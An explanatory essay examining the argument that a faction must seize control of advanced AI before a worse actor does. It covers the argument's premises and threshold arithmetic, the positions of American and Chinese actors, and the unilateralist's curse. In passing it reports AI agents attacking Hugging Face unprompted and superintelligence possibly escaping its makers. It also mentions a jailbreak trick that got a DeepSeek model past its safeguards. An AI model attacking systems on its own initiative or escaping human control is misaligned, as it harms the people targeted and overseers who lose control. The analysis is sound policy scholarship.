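# The argument that one must take control of advanced AI before a worse actor does

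## What the argument claims and what it depends on

Governments, companies and safety-minded groups have all used the preemption argument to justify wanting control of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. They argue that if they hold back, a worse actor will gain control of the technology and use it to dominate everyone else. Their restraint would then protect nobody, so the responsible choice is to take control first. In the best-known version, a coalition of democracies must secure a decisive lead over China, but the reasoning is the same when a company applies it to a careless competitor, or when a group inside a company applies it to the chief executive.

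A faction is any actor able to try for control of advanced AI, whether a state, a coalition, a company or a group inside one. A seizure is the gaining of control over advanced AI that others cannot effectively contest or check, by any route, including conquest, a coup, or pulling so far ahead that nobody can object any more. Having the best model on the market is not a seizure, and neither is being a year ahead, as long as others can still catch up, bargain or refuse.

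### From building first to taking power

People use the argument to defend very different acts, one of which is building advanced AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field) as a policy in which the wish to get there before others drives most of what an actor does about AI. A state that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this approach in 2024 when it recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

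Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that develops the Claude models, argues for a lasting lead over a rival that stays in the contest, which is a different aim from taking control. It calls for tighter American export controls on chips, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The company thinks better controls and less distillation might let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It fears that powerful AI would free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers, and that close competition would push developers on both sides to skimp on safety. It also objects to the word "race", because there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won.

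A third use of the argument is to justify disarming rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI far beyond any human mind, could stop every other AI programme by threat or attack. Some who expect such superiority would rather use it to bargain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued for an American victory, proposed that once victory was certain, the United States should offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. This is gentler than a disabling strike, but it would work only because China would know that it had lost.

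The last use is the least discussed in public. A faction inside a state or company could reason that it must take command of the most powerful systems before a worse president, general or executive does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this kind of outcome among the catastrophic risks of AI: an individual or group gains control of a fully obedient AGI and uses it for world domination.

Someone can support export controls, building first or holding a lead without supporting the disarming of rivals or a seizure of power at home. A lead leaves other people able to correct the leader's mistakes, including a mistake about how dangerous the rival was, but disarming rivals removes that ability. Someone can also favour a lead so that nobody seizes control and power stays divided, and a disabling strike would end that division. The reasons given for the milder policy can also count against the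 harsher one. For example, Anthropic holds that democratically elected governments should be responsible for shaping the rules of AI. A company or a clique of officials that seized power would take that responsibility away from the governments that were preferred because they are accountable.

### The advantage at stake

The argument gets its urgency from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages that is enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may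 also require much more than the ability to destroy. A state that could wreck every other country but could not survive their retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure countries that fear its lead in AI, uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Under Bostrom's definition, a faction could have the advantage for six months and then lose it. The difference matters because people usually describe a permanent threat, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, and evidence that a rival might pull ahead for a while is not yet evidence of a permanent threat.

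Being ahead in AI also does not amount to dominance. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who think a lead would soon become dominance expect AI to take over most AI research, so that a small gap widens faster and faster. They then expect AI to produce weapons and defences that cheaply neutralise a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond by supposing that AI capability comes in numbered levels. A faction at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15 but gain nothing decisive over one at level 29. If so, the advantage depends on how far ahead a faction is, and there is no particular level at which the winner takes everything.

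An actor that gains a decisive strategic advantage might also not use it to take control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take control of the world. Whether the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage is debatable, but American leaders plainly did less with it than they could have attempted. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article on Bostrom's work, reports his view that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. If the feared actor is a human government, though, anyone arguing for preemption has to show that the government would use its advantage to take control.

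### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following.

1. If the faction holds back, someone else will seize control of advanced AI.
2. The likely seizer is worse than the faction.
3. Acting first would stop that seizer.
4. The faction's own control would be good enough.
5. No less drastic means would do.

Premise 1 combines several claims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for a national race assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, and that some other actor is racing or will. Each of these could be false while the others are true. A careful defender will not claim to be certain that all three are true, and does not need to. The argument depends instead on the threat probability, q, which is the chance that the worse actor seizes control if the faction holds back. The baseline is the course of events in which the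 faction holds back.

Premise 2 depends largely on what "worse" means. A government concerned only with its own security needs the rival's victory to be worse for itself, and any government can claim this about any rival. The claim that a faction morally ought to win requires more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, on a cosmopolitan view of morality, that faction's victory must be much better for the world. One might hold, for instance, that liberal democracies are far less likely than autocracies to abuse such power.

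People easily confuse premises 2 and 4 because both concern the faction's merits. But a ruler can be better than a tyrant and still be bad, so showing that a rival is dreadful does not show that the faction would rule well. Premise 4 also assumes that the faction would be in control. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point where the dominance doctrine differs from what they call the extinction doctrine. Adherents of both expect roughly the same pace of progress, but adherents of the extinction doctrine think that humans will lose control of superintelligence. If they are right, the faction's good intentions would not matter, because no human faction would hold power.

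Premise 3 is a causal claim, so a faction could be right about everyone's character and still fail to stop anybody. Premise 5 requires a comparison with the alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international agreements with verification and enforcement, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, which they think would keep a rival from dominance at much lower risk than a race. The milder measures that the preemption argument is used to support are also alternatives. If export controls can keep democracies a year or two ahead, that is a reason to think disarming China is unnecessary.

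### How likely must the threat be?

Some arithmetic shows how the premises bear on one another. Let V_none be the value of a future in which nobody seizes control, V_self its value if the faction does, and V_rival its value if the worse actor does, in that descending order. Assume for the moment that if the faction tries to seize control it succeeds. Seizing then yields V_self for certain. Holding back yields V_rival with probability q and V_none otherwise, so its expected value is

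q × V_rival + (1 − q) × V_none.

Seizing has the higher expected value only when q is greater than the action threshold:

q* = (V_none − V_self) / (V_none − V_rival).

The numerator is what the world loses if the faction seizes control when nobody else would have. The denominator is what the world loses if the rival seizes control.

If, purely for illustration, a world without a seizure is worth 100, one under the faction 60 and one under the rival 0, the faction should act only if the threat probability exceeds 40/100, or 0.4. At 0.3, holding back is worth 70 and seizing 60, so the faction should hold back. At 0.5, holding back is worth only 50, so it should act. But if the faction has overestimated its own rule, which would actually be worth 30, the threshold rises to 0.7. It should then hold back at 0.5, even though the rival is as dangerous as before.

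The estimate of the rival matters as much. The table, whose numbers are again only illustrative, varies one judgement at a time.

| V_none | V_self | V_rival | Action threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.20 |

A faction that rates its rival as merely bad, at 40, needs to be two-thirds sure of the threat before it acts, but a one-in-five chance is enough if it rates the same rival as an unmatched horror, at −100. The calculation gives these thresholds whether or not the ratings are accurate.

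The faction should therefore compare its own rule with the baseline, which is a gamble between the rival's rule and nobody's. Being better than the rival is not enough. V_self exceeds V_rival in every row of the table, yet every row also has threat probabilities at which the faction should do nothing. Some enthusiasts might reply that their own rule would be better than a world without a seizure. On that view, the threshold falls below zero and they should act even if no rival exists. But this is an argument for their rule itself, and they should not present it as a reluctant response to a rival.

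### What the rule leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that the faction's attempt succeeds. But at most one party can win a race, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and the party that starts it may not win. Competitors can steal a leader's models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be secure enough to prevent theft by a well-resourced state. Suppose that an attempt succeeds half the time and that failure is as bad as the rival's rule. If the faction's rule is worth 60, the attempt is now worth 30, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7, just as it would if the faction's rule were worth half as much and success were certain.

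Failure could be even worse than that, because a superintelligence might escape its makers and end up in control itself. Rendall and his co-authors add this danger to the older dangers of an arms race. If half of all attempts end in a disaster worth −100, the average attempt is worth −20 and the threshold probability comes to 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, even certainty that the rival would seize control would not justify trying. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the faction, because a rival that seized control might also lose control of the AI, and V_rival should include that chance.

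An attempt can also provoke the people it is aimed at. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, governments that expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage may fear for their countries' survival and be tempted into preventive conflict, which means attacking a threat before it has fully developed. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Yet they think unfounded worries about a first strike could still make states quicker to attack in a crisis, especially because AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can. Any estimate of the attempt's value should include the harm from such a war, which would fall on the faction even if it never meant to attack anyone.

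The hardest omission to repair is that the rule treats q, the threat probability, as a fact about the rival and leaves out how the faction's own actions may change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, because it persuades them that they too must avoid being dominated. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race to AGI was under way, and they warned that believing in one could bring it about. Rendall and colleagues still held in 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the danger comes partly from mutual fear, a faction's own actions can raise the threat probability above the threshold at which the rule favours seizing control. Suppose the probability starts at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4. The faction follows the rule and decides against seizing control, but builds at full speed as a precaution.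 This frightens its rival into speeding up, which raises the probability to 0.5, and the same rule now gives the faction reason to seize control.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the rival would race regardless. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a contest between two players in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins both. Because both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, the loss appears identically in their payoffs and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. A bigger potential catastrophe therefore doesn't restrain either player. But Tan starts the model with the race already in progress and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because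 they think no real state is in that position. The disagreement is largely about which situation the world is in, and that depends partly on what the faction considering action decides to do.

Every number in the rule is also an estimate, usually made by the faction that wants to act. When any one of several well-meaning actors can do something alone, it happens too often, because the most optimistic of them decides for all. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a general reason for caution. That caution usually assumes that nothing terrible happens if everyone holds back. On the preemption argument, this assumption is false because a worse actor is waiting. This leaves open whether the presence of a worse rival excuses a faction from the usual caution about acting alone.

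## Who has made the argument, and whom each names as the worse actor

Most people who make the preemption argument in public are American, and most of them name the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the worse actor. Technology executives have made the argument about each other since at least 2015. Chinese officials describe American dominance of AI as a danger to China and to poorer countries, but do not say that China should therefore take control first. These speakers often describe their rivals in similar terms, but they differ more in what they want for themselves, from a place among the leading developers to a superiority that no other state could resist.

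### Two American proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest early case for an American victory in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He draws an analogy with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country one to three years ahead in AI might have as large a military advantage as the coalition had. He thinks it could even disable a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging missile forces with swarms of tiny drones.

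Aschenbrenner did not claim in 2024 that China was close to this, and rated its best models as comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought that China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and could steal the algorithms it lacked from American companies with poor security. He conceded that he did not know what the CCP intended. His case depends on the party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, and on what any dictator could do with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police, which could end the coups and uprisings that have threatened every past dictatorship. In terms of the threshold rule, he sets V_rival so low that even a modest threat probability would justify acting.

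Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because, he says, he believes in freedom: he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep the mechanisms by which societies find and correct their errors. This is a strong defence of premise 2, the claim that the actor likely to seize control otherwise is worse, because it doesn't require Americans to be wise or good. It fits less well with the superiority he wants for them, because competition between states also corrects errors, and a country that could disarm all the others would no longer face that competition. He also warns that anyone who held such power would find it hard not to use it.

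He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly for safety. He thinks that with only two months, it would rush to build systems far smarter than people without stopping to check them, but that two years would let it spend six months on safety at a critical moment and still be ahead. He dismisses a treaty because a country could gain too much by cheating. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, whereas a secret AI project that got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants the United States to offer China a settlement only once American victory is certain, and to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. That would be a seizure of control even if the United States governed kindly, since no other state could effectively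 contest it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a softer version, which he called an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the advantage to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

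*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, observes that advocates of racing typically avoid the term "decisive strategic advantage", and quotes Amodei's "robust military superiority" alongside Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage. Amodei's phrase is weaker, because a coalition could be militarily superior to China while China kept enough nuclear weapons to refuse any demand. But the last step of Amodei's plan works only if adversaries conclude that they can't win, and at that point the two proposals are hard to tell apart. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, says that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, speak of an entente, while others, whom he does not name, privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". A policy of denying chips to China would look the same from outside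 whichever of these aims its supporters had.

### From a campaign to a government goal

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win the "AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The investor Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global domination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this argument benefits the people who make it. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but Andreessen's essay shows that this one can justify removing limits on American companies as easily as imposing them on Chinese ones.

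In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan says the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, a phrase Amodei had avoided. Dominance in the plan mostly means having the largest AI industry and setting the standards that other countries adopt. On China, the plan told the government to assess Chinese models for security risks, enforce chip export controls more strictly and bring allies' protections into line, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). These measures are milder than "dominance" suggests, since none would disarm China or let the United States dictate to it. CNAS complains that the Department of Commerce had since published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late.

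Anthropic's witnesses have argued before Congress for a lead in AI. Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee in June that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI built in democracies would be better for all of humanity. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, worries about who will command an obedient machine. In December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let the CCP catch up. He added that Anthropic had stopped selling its models to companies majority-owned from restricted countries such as China, wherever they operate.

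*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a secure national programme, combined from the start with offensive counterintelligence that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". Otherwise, it argues, the United States could reach the last stage of the race with chips and software that the CCP had already compromised. This proposal goes much further than export controls, which make a rival's work slower and more expensive. It calls for sabotage before anyone has won, when the American programme might itself be failing.

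### Anthropic's case for a lasting lead

Anthropic gave the most detailed version of the democratic case in *2028*, published in May 2026. The paper describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and secured the one-to-two-year lead Anthropic hopes for. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the democracies have.

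Anthropic gives four main reasons for wanting the first outcome. The first is repression. It points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and biometric data to watch people on a scale that human officers could not manage, and to China's export of such tools to other autocrats. On the military balance, Anthropic says that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek's models, to coordinate unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP would have been the first to use it.

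The third reason is safety, which covers two arguments. The first is that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The second is the worry about close races, to which Anthropic adds that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This worry would apply even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. It also applies to a close race between two American companies, which a lead over China would not slow.

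Amodei had made the same point about close races in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked how someone from a movement that had warned for years against racing could support export controls. Amodei said the two positions were not really opposed, and that he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

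The last reason is bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that the United States needs leverage but argues that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI development if the agreement would leave it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. If he is right, a large lead helps in negotiations only when the United States is prepared to give some of it up.

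Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic denies that either side can win for good. It expects an "ongoing contest for advantage", in which China would match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic appears to ask only for a lead, but in its favourable scenario that lead keeps growing. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI systems help to build their successors. The lead also attracts allies, whose support widens it, while Chinese companies sell to hardly anyone outside a small group of autocracies. A lead that grows this way could become decisive even if nobody intended that.

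Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a nation even three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The upper end of the lead that Anthropic recommends is two years. If both estimates are sound, that is one year short of a gap at which the other side could hardly fight. The paper sets no upper limit on the lead, though a company that wanted China to remain a serious competitor would presumably want to say how large a lead is too large.

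The June essay also revises the entente. Amodei still wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to outsiders, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Members would remain sovereign but would have to renounce AI-powered repression. He now accepts that some regimes may never join, and says the coalition should "contain and outcompete" those that don't. In 2024 he had hoped adversaries would give up competing. Containment is a more modest aim because it does not require their surrender, but it could last a very long time.

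Amodei also proposes limits on his own side. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January 2026 he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In June he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving courts or a review panel the power to switch such weapons off. These proposals are an attempt to satisfy premise 4, that the faction's own control would be good enough. Congress would have to pass many of them into law, and the race continues in the meantime.

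### Slowing down by no more than the lead

At the start of 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that slowing AI down much was untenable, because if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, but not about authoritarian countries. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

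Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says that projects associated with the CCP would run the risks of uncontrolled AI that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he says, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

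The first half of this explanation fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where Amodei writes that incidents less severe than the attack on Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should behave as if the attack had been its own. By his own account, then, American companies are not yet careful enough, though they may well be more careful than Chinese ones.

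Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what the lead consists of. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and it would still be unclear which country could defeat the other. This is a particular problem for Amodei's rule, because democracies cannot tell how far they may slow down if they cannot measure their lead.

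The rule also allows less time than Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the danger, but in May Anthropic said only that the American lead was "at least several months". If the lead is well under a year, democracies acting alone cannot delay as long as he recommends without losing it. They must either lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei wants to do both. He supports tighter controls on chips, and he also refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. Lorenzo Falcucci points out that reference in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, but doubts that China will negotiate after being described as a grave danger.

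Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. He called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Sweta Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, thinks democracies can give up some of a lead to make AI safer. Trump does not want to give up any of it. He also speaks as though AI can be won outright, which Anthropic denies, but he does not say what the winner would then do to the loser. Meanwhile, his government was preparing for talks with China about AI, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged both countries to use those talks to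 discuss slowing down.

In the weeks that followed, several analysts argued that Amodei's limit was too strict. Avi Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published at the end of October, that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that slowing down would leave most of it intact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy or learn from American work. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy, so a month of American delay may shorten the American lead by less than a month. Both analyses keep the aim of staying ahead of China and dispute only how much of the lead would be lost by slowing down, so they give supporters of the preemption argument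 a reason to be more careful without abandoning it.

### The same reasoning among companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent laboratory working towards general AI, in 2014. Altman's email contains the first two premises of the preemption argument, with Google as the worse actor. He, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to spread AI as widely as possible. That plan fell well short of taking control of AI, and would have made OpenAI a counterweight to Google rather than a replacement for it.

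Two years later the founders were applying the argument to one another. Musk wanted control of a new company structure they were discussing. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, in an email that also came out in the litigation. He reminded Musk of Musk's fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which Sutskever and Brockman shared. For the same reason, they objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They were making nearly the same argument about a colleague as about a rival company, but using it to oppose anyone having absolute control.

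Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2023 he founded xAI, presenting it as a third option beside Google and the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. By then he regarded OpenAI as a worse actor too. He accused it of training its models to lie, and promised an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible. As he had with OpenAI, he justified entering the field by arguing that the companies already in it could not be trusted with advanced AI.

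Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Looking back in September 2026, Amodei described the company's position as a middle way between building AI too fast, which would be reckless, and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In its document guiding Claude's behaviour, Anthropic names a wider class of worse actors, developers who care less about safety. It argues there that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful developers should be at the frontier. Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, once suggested to Amodei that a cynic would say such talk of a mission was marketing.

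The strategy Amodei describes depends on having rivals. Anthropic wants to show that a careful company can succeed, so that competitors copy its methods in what he calls a "race to the top". If Anthropic seized control, it would have no competitors left to influence. The strategy is therefore an argument for joining the race, and its main drawback is that it adds one more strong competitor to a race that Anthropic's founders considered dangerous. Tegmark describes a camp of AI safety advocates who reason this way. They say that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own group had better build it.

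The executives now say that no single company should win. Kumari reports that in 2026 Altman named two great dangers: losing human control over AI and concentrating too much power in one person or company. In his June essay, Amodei recalled the East India Company, a business that came to act like a state, and wrote that AI could not safely be entrusted entirely to either companies or governments. He gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example of a check and said the industry needed stronger ones. If sincere, these statements rule out a seizure of control by the speaker's own company as firmly as one by a competitor. They leave open what a company would do if it came to believe that a competitor was about to win.

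### What Chinese officials call the danger

Chinese officials answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and benefit nobody. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook, full of provisions for containing China under the pretext of safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reproduces a longer extract, in which the newspaper says the essay is meant to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance. The Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, after American security agencies alleged that Chinese developers were copying American models on a large scale.

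Some Chinese commentators suspected a commercial motive. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to the pressure that cheap Chinese open models put on his company. The publication Transformer had earlier suggested a similar motive for Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for a race.

The statement closest to the preemption argument is an essay by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. According to WYSO, he cited the capabilities of technology from Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that certain nations and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on Chinese infrastructure. In May, Anthropic had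 described nearly the same scenario with the sides reversed, imagining that the CCP had a model like Mythos. Chen was concerned with the real model, which was in American hands. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to a Gatling gun and his own side to people still sharpening swords.

Chen thus supplies much of premise 1, that others are gaining a dangerous power, and a version of premise 2, that they are hostile. He judges who is "worse" by China's interests, or really the party's, because the ideological security he wants to protect includes the CCP's hold on power. The Foreign Ministry and Xi Jinping appeal to a broader interest. On their account, American dominance would harm every country that depends on American technology. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among the countries of the Global South and has presented China as a pioneer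 of open-source AI.

None of these statements says that China must gain control of advanced AI before the United States does. They object to hegemony and call for access, openness and a share in making the rules. China does also want to lead. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but included no goal of disarming anyone. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government plans in private, and a state that is behind has good reason to speak against dominance whatever it would do if it were ahead. Still, these statements do not support the claim that Beijing has announced an intention to seize control.

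Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by WYSO, thinks the US and Chinese governments each want to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. She asks what cooperation on safety could look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to the most advanced chips. Anthropic thinks those restrictions would make such cooperation possible.

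## The unilateralist's curse in its original form

Factions that make the preemption argument usually act on their own estimates of the danger, which would cause trouble even if all of them were honest and public-spirited. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors to act too often when any of them can act alone. In one of its examples, any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic nation, which need not be selfish or reckless, estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead.

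### The model

Suppose that N actors are each considering a project that any of them could carry out alone. The project has a true value, V*, which measures its contribution to the common good and may be positive or negative. If nobody acts, the value is zero. Every actor wants the project to happen if V* is positive and not otherwise, but each has only an estimate of V*, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero, so no actor is biased towards optimism. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive.

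Now suppose that the project is harmful, so V* is below zero. An actor will mistake it for a good one only if its error is greater than −V*, which is the size of the harm. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. A single actor then rightly holds back with probability F(−V*) and wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The project goes ahead unless all of them hold back, so the probability that it goes ahead is

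P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

As long as large errors are possible, F(−V*) is below 1, so its Nth power approaches zero as N grows. With enough actors, somebody will almost certainly carry out the harmful project.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a project whose true value is −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor would make the mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor makes it is 29% with two actors and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues report that it passes 50% with four, though it is 49.9% with four and 58% with five. Errors are much less likely to stop a good project. With four actors and a true value of +1, the project would be stopped only if all four underestimated its value by more than 1, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand.

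The curse is in a sense the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Under the theorem, if people's errors are independent and each person is more often right than wrong, their collective judgement improves as the group grows. But when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the action's value, which gets worse as the group grows. With four actors, that estimate is on average about one standard deviation too high, and with twenty, nearly two.

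The damage is greatest when nobody can undo the project. Even when somebody can, people waste effort reversing it and may fight over whether they should. A seizure of control over advanced AI would be very hard to undo.

### Why the most optimistic actor should doubt itself

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If several bidders estimate the value of an oil field and their average estimate is about right, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. A sensible bidder therefore bases their bid on what the field would be worth if everyone else turned out to value it less.

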